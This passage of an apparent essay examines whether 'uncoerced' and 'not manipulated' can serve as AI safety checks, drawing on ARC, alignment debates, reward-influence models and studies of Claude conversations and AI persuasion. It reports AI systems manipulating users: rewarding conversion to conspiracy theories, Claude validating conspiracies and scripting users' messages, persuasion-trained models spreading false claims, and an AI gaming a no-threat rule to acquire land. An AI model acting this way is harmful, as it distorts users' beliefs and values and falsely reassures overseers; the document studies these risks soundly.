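These findings are tentative because the groups were small, and researchers who repeated a sample of experimental philosophy studies got the original result about 70% of the time. The wording of the questions may matter too. In a related experiment, people called a company's harmful side effects intentional more readily than its helpful ones. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, reports that this difference disappeared when people could instead answer that the chief executive had knowingly brought the effects about. Phillips and Knobe offered only one statement about force, so some people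 may have disagreed with it because they wanted to say that the captain had no excuse. Zimmerman separates coercion from excuse, arguing that someone who kills under threat is coerced but had an obligation to resist.

A survey of economists fits the same pattern. *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (Cato Unbound, 2007) describes a questionnaire that an economist sent to 659 colleagues who had signed a statement in favour of a higher minimum wage. Of the 95 who replied, more than half said that the minimum wage law was not coercive in any significant sense, although the state enforces it against employers who pay less. The survey had no comparison group of opponents, so it can't show that approval of the law caused this answer.

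### How much must an AI know about values?

If "forced" works this way, a reporter has to know something about people's moral views to answer a question about force as they would. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, made a more general argument of this kind about AI's side effects. Any useful AI has some impact on the world, and people want to rule out large or dangerous impacts, but which impacts count as large or dangerous depends on human values. Stirring the air in a room moves an enormous number of molecules without bothering anyone, while moving a few in someone's brain could kill them. Armstrong thought that an AI able to make a cup of tea without unacceptable side effects would need to know so much about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned.

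Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a safe AI must contain some information about human values but considered this a weak conclusion, because even GPT-3, an early language model, contained a great deal. Shah wanted an AI to do what a well-meaning human assistant would do, which does not require knowing what people would want in exotic philosophical cases. Another participant said that an assistant could follow the instruction "Help me, avoid anything I would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt", though it is demanding. "Work out exactly what I value and maximise it" is far harder to follow, and a mistake would do far more damage.

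Armstrong replied with a harder case, in which the AI knows that its actions will determine which of two advanced AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in a situation it has never faced. Shah thought the AI should explain the consequences and ask people what they want. If their answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how they want to be consulted, and if that also failed, it could pick at random. Armstrong thought the central issue was whether an AI could keep the world out of situations in which human preferences become ambiguous, which is close to what the warning rule requires.

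Shah's position works well in the slave case, because an AI needs only common moral knowledge to see that the owner is making a threat. But asking people whether they are being coerced is a poor way to settle the question, because their answer is useful only if they give it freely.

### Selling the land

Suppose a farmer earns $40,000 a year. AI-run firms start growing the same crops so cheaply that the farmer's income will fall to $5,000, too little to live on. One firm offers to buy the farm for a price that would provide $20,000 a year for life. The farmer sells, though nobody has made any threat, and in time every other landowner sells for the same reason.

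The farmer would rather accept the firm's proposal than keep the land and live on $5,000. Just before the proposal, the farmer could expect to keep the land and live on $5,000, so the proposal is an offer. If "normal" means last year's $40,000, refusing leaves the farmer much worse off than normal. But a baseline fixed by past dealings can have odd results in other cases, such as making a shop's ordinary price rise a threat, as Zimmerman notes.

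On Wertheimer's account, the answer depends on what the farmer is entitled to. If the firms may compete as they please and owe the farmer nothing, they have made an offer. If they owe the farmer a decent living to make up for destroying the old one, they are threatening to withhold it, and poverty leaves the farmer no reasonable choice but to sell. If the government, not the firms, owes the farmer that living, the firms have still only made an offer.

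Zimmerman would ask whether the firms prevented the farmers from getting something better. Their offer was coercive if they stopped the farmers from forming a cooperative and buying the same machines, but at most exploitative if they merely refused to lend the farmers any machines. It also matters whether we consider one firm or all of them together. Without this one firm, the others would still have driven the farmer's income down to $5,000, whereas without any of them it would still be $40,000. Zimmerman discusses the same choice for wages in a competitive market, where a single employer's offer may look harmless even though the whole system of offers does not.

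By contrast, a gunman might tell the farmer to sign over the land or die. The farmer did not expect to be shot for keeping the land, nobody ought to shoot the farmer, and the gunman is actively preventing the farmer from keeping both land and life.

| Standard | Gunman | Slave owner | AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was about to happen | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| What ought to happen (Wertheimer) | Threat | Threat | Depends on what the firms owe the farmer |
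| Preventing something better (Zimmerman) | Coercive | Coercive | Depends on what the firms blocked, singly or together |

The gunman's threat also counts as coercion under accounts that use no baseline. Joel Feinberg looks at the pressure on the victim's will, and Scott Anderson looks at the coercer's power to enforce a decision by violence.

### Moral words with clear answers

Moral judgment is not what makes "uncoerced" unclear. The verdict on the slave owner depends on a moral judgment that hardly anyone disputes. The case of the ink and the blazer has no clear answer, yet it depends on how much a person stands to lose, which need not involve morality. ARC can therefore accept that moral judgment is part of coercion and still expect clear answers about gunmen and slave owners.

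The land sales are harder for ARC. Someone could know every price, contract and motive and still not know what the firms owed the farmer. There may be a true answer in moral philosophy, but overseers who disagree about property have no agreed way to recognise it. Deferral was also supposed to leave this sort of question for later, but people would need at least part of the answer now to know whether the landowners who will help decide the question are free.

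Treating every such case as a warning would cause a very large number of false alarms. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that workers without capital of their own have no choice but to sell their labour and are therefore coerced. Nozick replied that a worker who must choose between a job and starvation still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. If the facts don't settle this dispute, almost every market economy would count as a warning under this rule, including prosperous ones that most people would want an AI to preserve.

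Removing moral terms from a definition of coercion can make it less useful. In *Are markets coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski discusses the legal scholar Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's right to exclude others. Hale's view gives a definite answer about the land, but Zwolinski points out that it also implies that a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. An alarm based on this definition would be useless to an overseer because it would go off for every right the state enforces.

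The opposite error is to ask only whether anyone made a threat. For the land sales, the answer is clearly "no", even if the firms leave every former owner poor. An AI searching for ways to acquire land under this rule would have good reason to ruin farmers first and then offer to buy their land without threatening them.

More specific questions help with both errors. Zwolinski suggests judging how serious coercion is by how directly someone controls people, how important the options they lose are, and what alternatives they still have. A reporter could say what would happen to a farmer who refused, how many other buyers there were, and whether the firms had blocked a cooperative. Even without agreeing on a definition of coercion, overseers could then prefer a plan that leaves farmers who refuse with enough to live on. That would protect the farmers' ability to say no, though an AI could leave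 them every option and still get the land by changing what they want.

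## Manipulated preferences: the advert that makes someone value paperclips

In ARC's hardest example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully picks a ten-second advert. Someone watches it and carries on with life. Five years later, after what feels like ordinary reflection, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nobody is threatened or loses an option at any point.

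Every narrow question about this person has a reassuring answer. They are alive and well, nobody has coerced them, and they make their own decisions. Someone who reviewed the five years day by day would find no day on which anything went wrong. Under the delegation scheme, which defines a good outcome by what people conclude after reflection, an AI should help with the paperclips. These answers are falsely reassuring, and the warning rule does not help because none of them ever becomes unclear.

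Christiano and colleagues raised this case and conceded that narrow elicitation can't handle it. Nobody can see how ten seconds of pictures would change someone's mind five years later, so a narrow reporter may attribute the change to chance, as with the tiny machines that influence which number someone picks. People then can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan. ELK should still reveal whether the happy people on camera are really alive, but not whether someone has tampered with what they will later want.

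A manipulative acquaintance could cause the same problem over dinner as a genius in advertising. A more exotic possibility is a virus that barely affects daily behaviour but slowly replaces a person's long-term values.

A more ambitious reporter could tell people when something they would disapprove of had influenced a decision. The ARC team thought their methods probably could not produce such a reporter, so they looked for a defence that does not require the AI to report manipulation.

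### Averaging over a thousand adverts

ARC's defence relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone arranges it. An advert picked at random would almost never make someone devoted to paperclips. Before watching, the viewer doesn't know how different adverts would affect their values, so they have no strong preference between them. ARC would have the AI consider all the future versions of the viewer that could result from adverts they would have been equally content to see, and go by the average of those versions' opinions.

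Suppose there are 1,000 such adverts and only one makes the person who sees it value paperclips. Each of the 1,000 future versions of the person scores two possible futures from 0 to 100. The version who saw the marketer's advert gives a future full of paperclips 100 and an ordinary future 0. The other 999 give the paperclip future 0 and the ordinary future 60.

| Whose opinion the AI follows | Paperclip future | Ordinary future |
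|---|---|---|
| The version who saw the marketer's advert | 100 | 0 |
| The average of all 1,000 versions | 0.1 | 59.94 |

An AI that follows the preferences of the person who saw the advert makes paperclips, while an AI that follows the average does not and has a reason to stop the person from seeing the advert. This holds even if nobody understands how the advert works or knows that it was manipulative.

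However, the AI has to average over the right alternatives. This is fairly easy if the AI chooses the advert itself, because it already predicts the results of many possible actions. If an outside marketer chooses the advert, the AI has to predict what would have happened under the options the marketer rejected.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano raised a case in which two AIs both try to manipulate the same person, so that whenever one fails, the other succeeds. Averaging over the first AI's adverts alone would then give 1,000 versions of the person who all love paperclips, so the average would have to cover both AIs' choices. If each AI has 1,000 adverts, one of which works, then 1,999 of the million combinations, or about 0.2%, make the person love paperclips, and the average viewer rejects them again. Christiano did not know whether an AI could realistically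 do this.

As with the delegation scheme, solving ELK may not be enough to answer such counterfactual questions, and ARC expects that they may remain an open problem. An AI might know that an adversary exists, and roughly what the adversary wants, without being able to list the adversary's options. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever abstract reasoning lets the AI foresee the adversary's success would also let it estimate the alternatives. They knew of no other alignment approach that needed counterfactuals for a similar reason, so they couldn't say whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

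### A thousand atmospheres

ARC also gave a counterexample to its own method. Humans evolved to breathe air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose that a slight change to the air causes no obvious problem at first but slowly drives people mad. The process is so gradual that by the time it has an effect, people's lives have become too unfamiliar for an outside observer to tell that anything is wrong.

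Now suppose the AI considers 1,000 atmospheres that all look equally acceptable, but only ordinary air keeps people sane. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the other 999 versions of a person all come to want the same senseless future. Each of them scores that future 60 and the sane version's choice 0, while the sane version scores its own choice 100 and the senseless future 0. Averaging the scores as before gives the sane version's choice 0.1 and the senseless future 59.94.

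Averaging fails here because it discounts a conclusion that turns up one time in a thousand, regardless of why it is rare. An adversary may have engineered it, or people may reach it only under special conditions that good thinking requires.

ARC's patch is to favour the average by default but let certain arguments override it. One such argument is that a particular situation most resembles the conditions to which people are adapted. This argument supports choosing ordinary air, even though it is only one atmosphere in a thousand. It does not support the marketer's advert, which is no closer to those conditions than the other 999. The AI only has to notice that the air is different and be cautious, even if it does not know why a different atmosphere would drive people mad.

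Christiano and colleagues expect this to be easier than catching a manipulator, because the atmosphere is not an adversary. An AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. They see the danger as a general one that fast technological change would create anyway, rather than an alignment problem.

The normal conditions for air are easy to identify because anyone can measure pressure and oxygen, but the normal conditions for human reflection are much less obvious. A year of daily conversations with a brilliant AI tutor resembles both an education from a great teacher and a year with a skilled con artist. Writing and universities also changed the conditions in which people reflect, and few people would want an AI to have protected their ancestors from them. Applying the patch therefore requires already having a view about which changes improve people's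 thinking.

### Filtering out good arguments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, asked in the same comments why averaging would not filter out good arguments as well as bad ones. For example, a friend might tell you something that ought to change your values.

Suppose a slave owner in 1750 would have been equally happy to dine with any of 1,000 people, and only one of them, an abolitionist, would have changed his mind about slavery. The numbers are the same as in the paperclip advert case. An AI that followed the average preferences of the 1,000 people the owner could have become after dinner would support slavery.

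Christiano accepted the point. If the method works, it filters out anything in the environment that significantly changes people's values, unless they specifically want it. For example, people specifically want to eat food rather than a random arrangement of atoms, so the AI does not have to average over everything they might put in their mouths. They can also have preferences about which arguments they hear. But if they can't decide whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even define the difference, Christiano wrote that "you're on your own", because the method will not give the AI a reason to work it out for them.

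Christiano mentioned some other things people could do:

- They could split up and reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge who is safe to talk to, perhaps by looking at each person's history.
- They could talk only to people they trust.
- They could commit early to avoiding certain risks, such as powerful AI advisers, although Christiano warned that the time for such commitments was quickly running out.

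All of these would prevent people from learning some of what they now learn from one another, and even a trusted friend may have seen the marketer's advert. Christiano did not expect a single mechanism to solve both this problem and ELK. Dai replied that the report had seemed to attempt something more ambitious, and suggested adding that letting helpful arguments through would require further ideas.

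Averaging still has some merit, because good arguments may turn up along many different paths, whereas a trick may work along only one. Over a lifetime, or several generations, most of the 1,000 slave owners or their descendants might meet some argument against slavery, which would move the average. But this depends on how long the AI waits and on whether people's thinking tends to improve, since the versions in the 999 bad atmospheres also converge, but on nonsense.

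Dai and Christiano discussed a related problem in 2018, in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post about whether an AI can learn to help people while keeping them in control. Christiano granted that even such an AI would leave important questions unsolved, including whether people can avoid "value drift" while they deliberate. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, so an aligned AI can still make a serious moral mistake. By this definition, an AI that tries to protect its user from the marketer and fails is aligned but not competent enough. That may be a sensible way to divide up research, but deferral still fails whenever somebody else has determined people's conclusions, even if their AI meant well.

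### Honest philosophy and philosophy written to persuade

Dai raised a similar problem with Rohin Shah in the discussion of AI side effects where Shah had argued that an AI only needs to act as a well-meaning assistant would. In Dai's example, people receive philosophical messages, some from honest thinkers and others from an AI that has optimized every sentence to persuade. Dai argued that unless people's own AIs can tell the two kinds apart, incautious people will read the messages and end up with corrupted values, while cautious people will throw them all away and lose the chance to discuss philosophy with the rest of humanity.

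Shah hoped that an AI could usually recognise philosophy written to persuade, or could at least present equally persuasive counterarguments. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to recognise it, given that sound philosophy can also be very persuasive. Presenting counterarguments might make things worse, because your friends would be afraid to send you their ideas in case your AI used superhuman skill to talk you into the opposite view.

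Shah then suggested that the AI could help even if it did not know that someone had written a letter to manipulate you. It might know of good counterarguments that the letter left out, and could tell you that the letter looked one-sided. It could also tell you that other letters you might have received would have convinced you of the opposite, and ask whether you still wanted to read this one. If the letter persuaded the AI too, and the AI knew of no counterarguments, you would be in trouble, but Shah saw no particular reason to expect that.

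Dai objected that people can also fall for bad counterarguments. A capable AI would always know of some persuasive reply, so its warning would apply to every letter, honest or not. Looking at the replies the AI had found would also be unsafe.

This objection resembles the one about averaging. Shah's test compares the letter you received with others you might have received, and flags manipulation if your conclusion depends on which one arrived. That dependence is a sign of manipulation only if honest arguments don't produce it too, but for people who could be talked into almost anything, every argument produces it, including honest ones.

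Shah and Dai also disagreed about how much this matters. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000 and thought a failure of alignment was roughly 100 times as likely to cause one, but called these figures very fake. Dai thought a failure of alignment was between 1 and 5 times as likely. Neither had data behind these figures, which mostly reflect their intuitions.

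### Bob and the conspiracy theories

ARC described its averaging only informally. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of the wider problem of what an AI should aim for when its own actions change what people want.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts in steps. At each step, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function R scores the result. R usually stays the same. They add a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as s. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy (a rule for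 choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
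| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to recover. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, and the AI's designers have to decide which Bob's scores to use. Three obvious choices, for a run of H steps, are:

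```
Real-time reward:  add up R_θt at each step  (what Bob wants at the time)
Initial reward:    add up R_θ0 at each step  (what Bob wanted at the start)
Final reward:      add up R_θH at each step  (what Bob wants at the end)
```

Over ten steps that begin with ordinary Bob, the real-time total is 10 × 10 = 100 if the AI does nothing. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, he scores the first step −100 and the other nine 100 each, for a total of 800. An AI that maximises real-time reward therefore converts him. It would do so even over three steps, where the total is 100 if it converts him and 30 if it does nothing.

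Final reward is worse still, because the converted Bob also scores the first step, which brings the total to 1,000. Under this objective, converting Bob increases the total reward even if there is only one step.

The initial reward objective protects ordinary Bob, because he scores ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the same objective keeps him one, and the AI would convert him back if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

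An AI that scores everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet once he became one. The AI maximises his initial reward by turning him into a poet and keeping him one, even though as a poet he scores every step at −10.

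Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table applies each to ordinary Bob over ten steps.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he starts with |
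| Natural shifts | Those he would have had if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | May prevent the AI from doing anything useful |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
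| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI adopt a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI picks one to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This permits influence that all the selves welcome. For Bob, only inaction passes, because the two Bobs disagree about everything.

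Changing how far ahead the AI looks does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a person whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could. Looking only a short way ahead prevents slow manipulation, but it encourages clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later.

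### Doing nothing about the advert

Several of these objectives measure influence against what would happen if the AI did nothing. That is the wrong comparison for the paperclip advert, because if the viewer's AI does nothing, the marketer still shows the advert and the viewer comes to love paperclips. The constrained objective would forbid the AI to block the advert, because blocking it changes how the viewer's preferences develop. ParetoUD would also forbid it, because the paperclip-loving self would be worse off than if the AI did nothing.

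Christiano and colleagues had recognised this danger. They do not favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include sophisticated adversaries. Their average is closest to the natural-shifts objective, but it covers many worlds that look equally good to the person, not only the one in which the AI does not intervene.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds another fault with the same baseline. Comparing an AI's effects with no intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but it is not enough when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. An AI that talked somebody out of gambling would change how that person's preferences naturally develop. The paper concludes that once a model includes changing preferences, designers must also say which changes are improvements.

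Carroll and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Every objective they considered either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when someone's preferences change.

### Is "manipulated" unclear, or only hidden?

A second example from Carroll and colleagues seems to show that the facts don't settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which will give her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energized Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she approves of nudging her tired self. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would also want it to nudge Diana,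 and no objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can give both results.

This result holds within the model, which leaves out a lot. The conspiracy theories are presumably false, while exercise probably is good for Diana. She may also have asked for a trainer, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. An AI could know these ordinary facts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model might include everything relevant, but they doubt that anyone could collect it all in practice. They also point out that they had assumed complete knowledge of what each self would say it wanted, and that even this did not settle what the AI should do.

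The missing information may lie in what caused the person's values to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgments change over time, argues that an AI should follow some changes of mind and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding their causes. For example, if people change their minds after thinking over all the information in front of them, their later judgments deserve more weight.

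In the paperclip case, the viewer's new preference has a definite cause. The marketer compared many adverts and chose this one because it would make the viewer value paperclips. Almost any other advert would have left the viewer still thinking that paperclips are for holding paper together. Someone who knew both facts would readily call this manipulation, so the question in ARC's hardest case has a definite answer, though it is hidden. A sufficiently ambitious reporter could reveal that answer, but a narrow one isn't required to.

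In the paperclip case, the fault lies in ARC's first premise, that a few plain facts are enough for safety. The person is still clearly alive, uncoerced and in charge of their decisions, but those facts aren't enough to make them safe. The natural fix is to add "not manipulated" to the list, but "manipulated" has many borderline cases.

Suppose a campaigner who wants people to stop eating meat tests 1,000 short films of real farm footage on volunteers. The campaigner releases the film that persuades the most volunteers, which is also the most upsetting. A viewer gives up meat, learns how the campaigner chose the film, and is glad to have seen it. A calmer film with the same information would not have changed the viewer's mind. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the campaigner manipulated the viewer, because the film was honest but worked by causing distress.

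Derek's case is unresolved for a different reason. If his AI encourages him openly and he knows that he may hate being a poet, nobody has manipulated him. It is still unclear whether the AI should serve his current wish to write or the wish he might later have that he had never started, and no undiscovered fact would settle the question.

As with the farmer who sold the land, an overseer could replace "Was this person manipulated?" with plainer questions, such as "Did anybody choose what this person saw in order to influence their values?" and "Would this person have reached the same conclusion after hearing the other side argued equally well?" In the marketer's case, the answers are fairly clear: "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, both of which are alarming. But good teachers also choose readings to influence what their students care about, so an AI that raised an alarm at every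 "yes" to the first question would raise one about most schools.

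## Manipulated preferences in practice: conversations with AI assistants

A conversation with an AI assistant leaves a complete written record. If "manipulated" has a clear meaning in ordinary cases, people who read the whole record should mostly agree on whether manipulation took place. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Other researchers have measured how much people agree when they label text as manipulative.

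### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The Claude study covers more than manipulation. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, say that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort this person's beliefs by wrongly convincing them that the land is degraded scrub. It could distort their value judgments by pressing them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their view, which they might submit to save time.

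A transcript rarely reveals what someone's own values are, so the researchers rated only the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this depends mostly on how far the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. The scale has four levels:

- **None:** A user asks about leaving a partner over incompatible hobbies, and the assistant helps them work out what matters to them.
- **Mild:** A user asks whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says flatly that it was.
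- **Moderate:** A user who wants to study art asks about their parents' preference for engineering. The assistant tells them their parents are right.
- **Severe:** A user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person, or says they trust the assistant's judgment above their own in several areas of life.

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. To protect privacy, no researcher read these conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

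| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

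In some of the severe conversations, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it called a user's partner "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, or wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. If an overseer asked whether anybody had chosen what these users saw in order to influence their values, the answer would usually be "no". Yet a user who adopts Claude's verdict on a marriage may hold a judgment that is not really their own. An overseer could therefore still be falsely reassured even if "not manipulated" were added to ARC's list of safety facts.

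### What the users thought

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message Claude wrote and saying "it wasn't me". When these signs involved value judgments or actions, users rated the conversations below average, partly because the signs often included expressions of regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average. Asking people whether they are happy with an AI's influence is therefore a poor safeguard, since it is least likely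 to reveal a problem when the AI has fully convinced them.

The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, because they did not interview users afterward. In the main sample, they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. The absence of such signs is weak evidence that Claude never changed anyone's values, because people may not notice such a change, or may notice it years later and never tell Claude.

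Approval matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. So this kind of training may not make the problem much worse, but developers can't rely on it to remove the problem. In the feedback sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kinds of conversation people rate had changed.

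### Is agreement better at the severe end?

To check the automatic ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74.29% of the time and came within one level 96.29% of the time.

Trained people do no better on a similar task. *FIGS* (2026) is about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Its human raters gave a conversation the same score on a four-point scale 53–55% of the time, and came within one point 91.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the conversations and scales differ.

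If ARC's argument is right, people should agree more about severe cases, where something has plainly gone wrong. The Claude study doesn't test this. It had only one human rater, so it can't show how much people agree with each other, and it reports Claude's accuracy for each scale but not for each level of severity. The within-one-level figure is especially unhelpful, because a rating of "moderate" for a severe conversation counts as a success.

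One result weakly supports the prediction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small filtering model wrongly discarded a smaller share of the moderate and severe cases than of the mild ones. But this test measures agreement between two Claude models, which might both miss the same cases.

The experiment with the preference model included an unclear case. Claude, acting as the grader, sometimes gave different classifications to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". People could reasonably disagree about whether those words leave the decision with the user.

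### When people label manipulation

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa or alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people each call half of a set of dialogues manipulative, they would agree on 50% of the dialogues by chance. If they agree on 80%, they are 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6.

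Annotators for *MentalManip* (2024) marked whether or not a dialogue contained manipulation. Annotators for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) chose from 11 manipulation techniques or "none", and annotators for *CLAIM* (2025) identified techniques in courtroom dialogues. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters judged conversations in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden incentive.

Two other projects gave raters an easier job. Raters for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked only at companion chatbots' replies to a user's goodbye, and sorted them into a few specific tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. For *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which deals with the manipulation of information, two people judged 100 samples and had access to all the evidence the dataset's creators had used.

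| Dataset | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CLAIM* | Techniques used in a courtroom dialogue | 0.41 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Which of 11 techniques appear, if any | 0.43 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | The tactic in a single turn | 0.47 |
| *MentalManip* | Whether a dialogue is manipulative | 0.60 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative a conversation is, from 1 to 5 | 0.61 |
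| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Manipulation of information, with full evidence | 0.78 |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | The tactic in a reply to a goodbye | 0.91 to 1 |

The texts and statistics differ too much for a strict ranking, but people agreed most when the categories were narrow or the evidence was complete. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from hidden facts, such as what a speaker knew or wanted, rather than from vagueness in the word "manipulation". A better test would have the same people label the same conversations before and after seeing the missing evidence.

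The goodbye messages support replacing "Was this person manipulated?" with plainer questions. On the five apps that used any of the listed tactics, an average of 37.4% of replies contained at least one, and the raters rarely disagreed about which. But a developer could train a chatbot to avoid every tactic on a short list and still find some other way to stop people leaving.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* offers the best evidence that extreme cases stay clear. Its two raters gave the same manipulation score to only 6 of 17 conversations, but the scores separated the conversations with a manipulative AI from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. People who can't agree whether a conversation deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it is not a 1. Scores for how far the AI pursued a hidden incentive averaged 4.54 out of 5 in the manipulative conversations and 1.42 in the others. However, the researchers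 designed the two groups to differ, and 17 conversations is a very small sample.

Automatic judges have these problems too. For *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation. Some people spread their scores from 0 to 120, while most of the AI's fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers put all the scores on a common scale, the correlation between the AI's and the people's was 0.459. *CogManip* treats this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. With so many dialogues, the correlation is certainly not a coincidence, but the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's. *CLAIM* has a different problem. It includes only dialogues on which most annotators agreed, so it doesn't test detectors on the cases that people dispute.

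### Changed minds and manipulated minds

Researchers can show that a conversation changed people's views without agreeing on what manipulation is. They assign people at random to different conversations, or to none, and compare their opinions afterwards. To call the change manipulation, researchers also need a standard for legitimate influence.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if a model had moved people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would bring that to about 15 points. Both methods increased persuasion more than using a larger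 model or tailoring arguments to the individual did.

The methods worked because they led the models to use more information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. It is hard to classify this as either honest persuasion or manipulation. Honest persuasion works by offering facts, but a person who changes their mind after hearing twenty true claims and five false ones has been partly informed and partly misled. The experiments measure the change in opinion and the errors, but they do not establish how many errors turn persuasion into manipulation.

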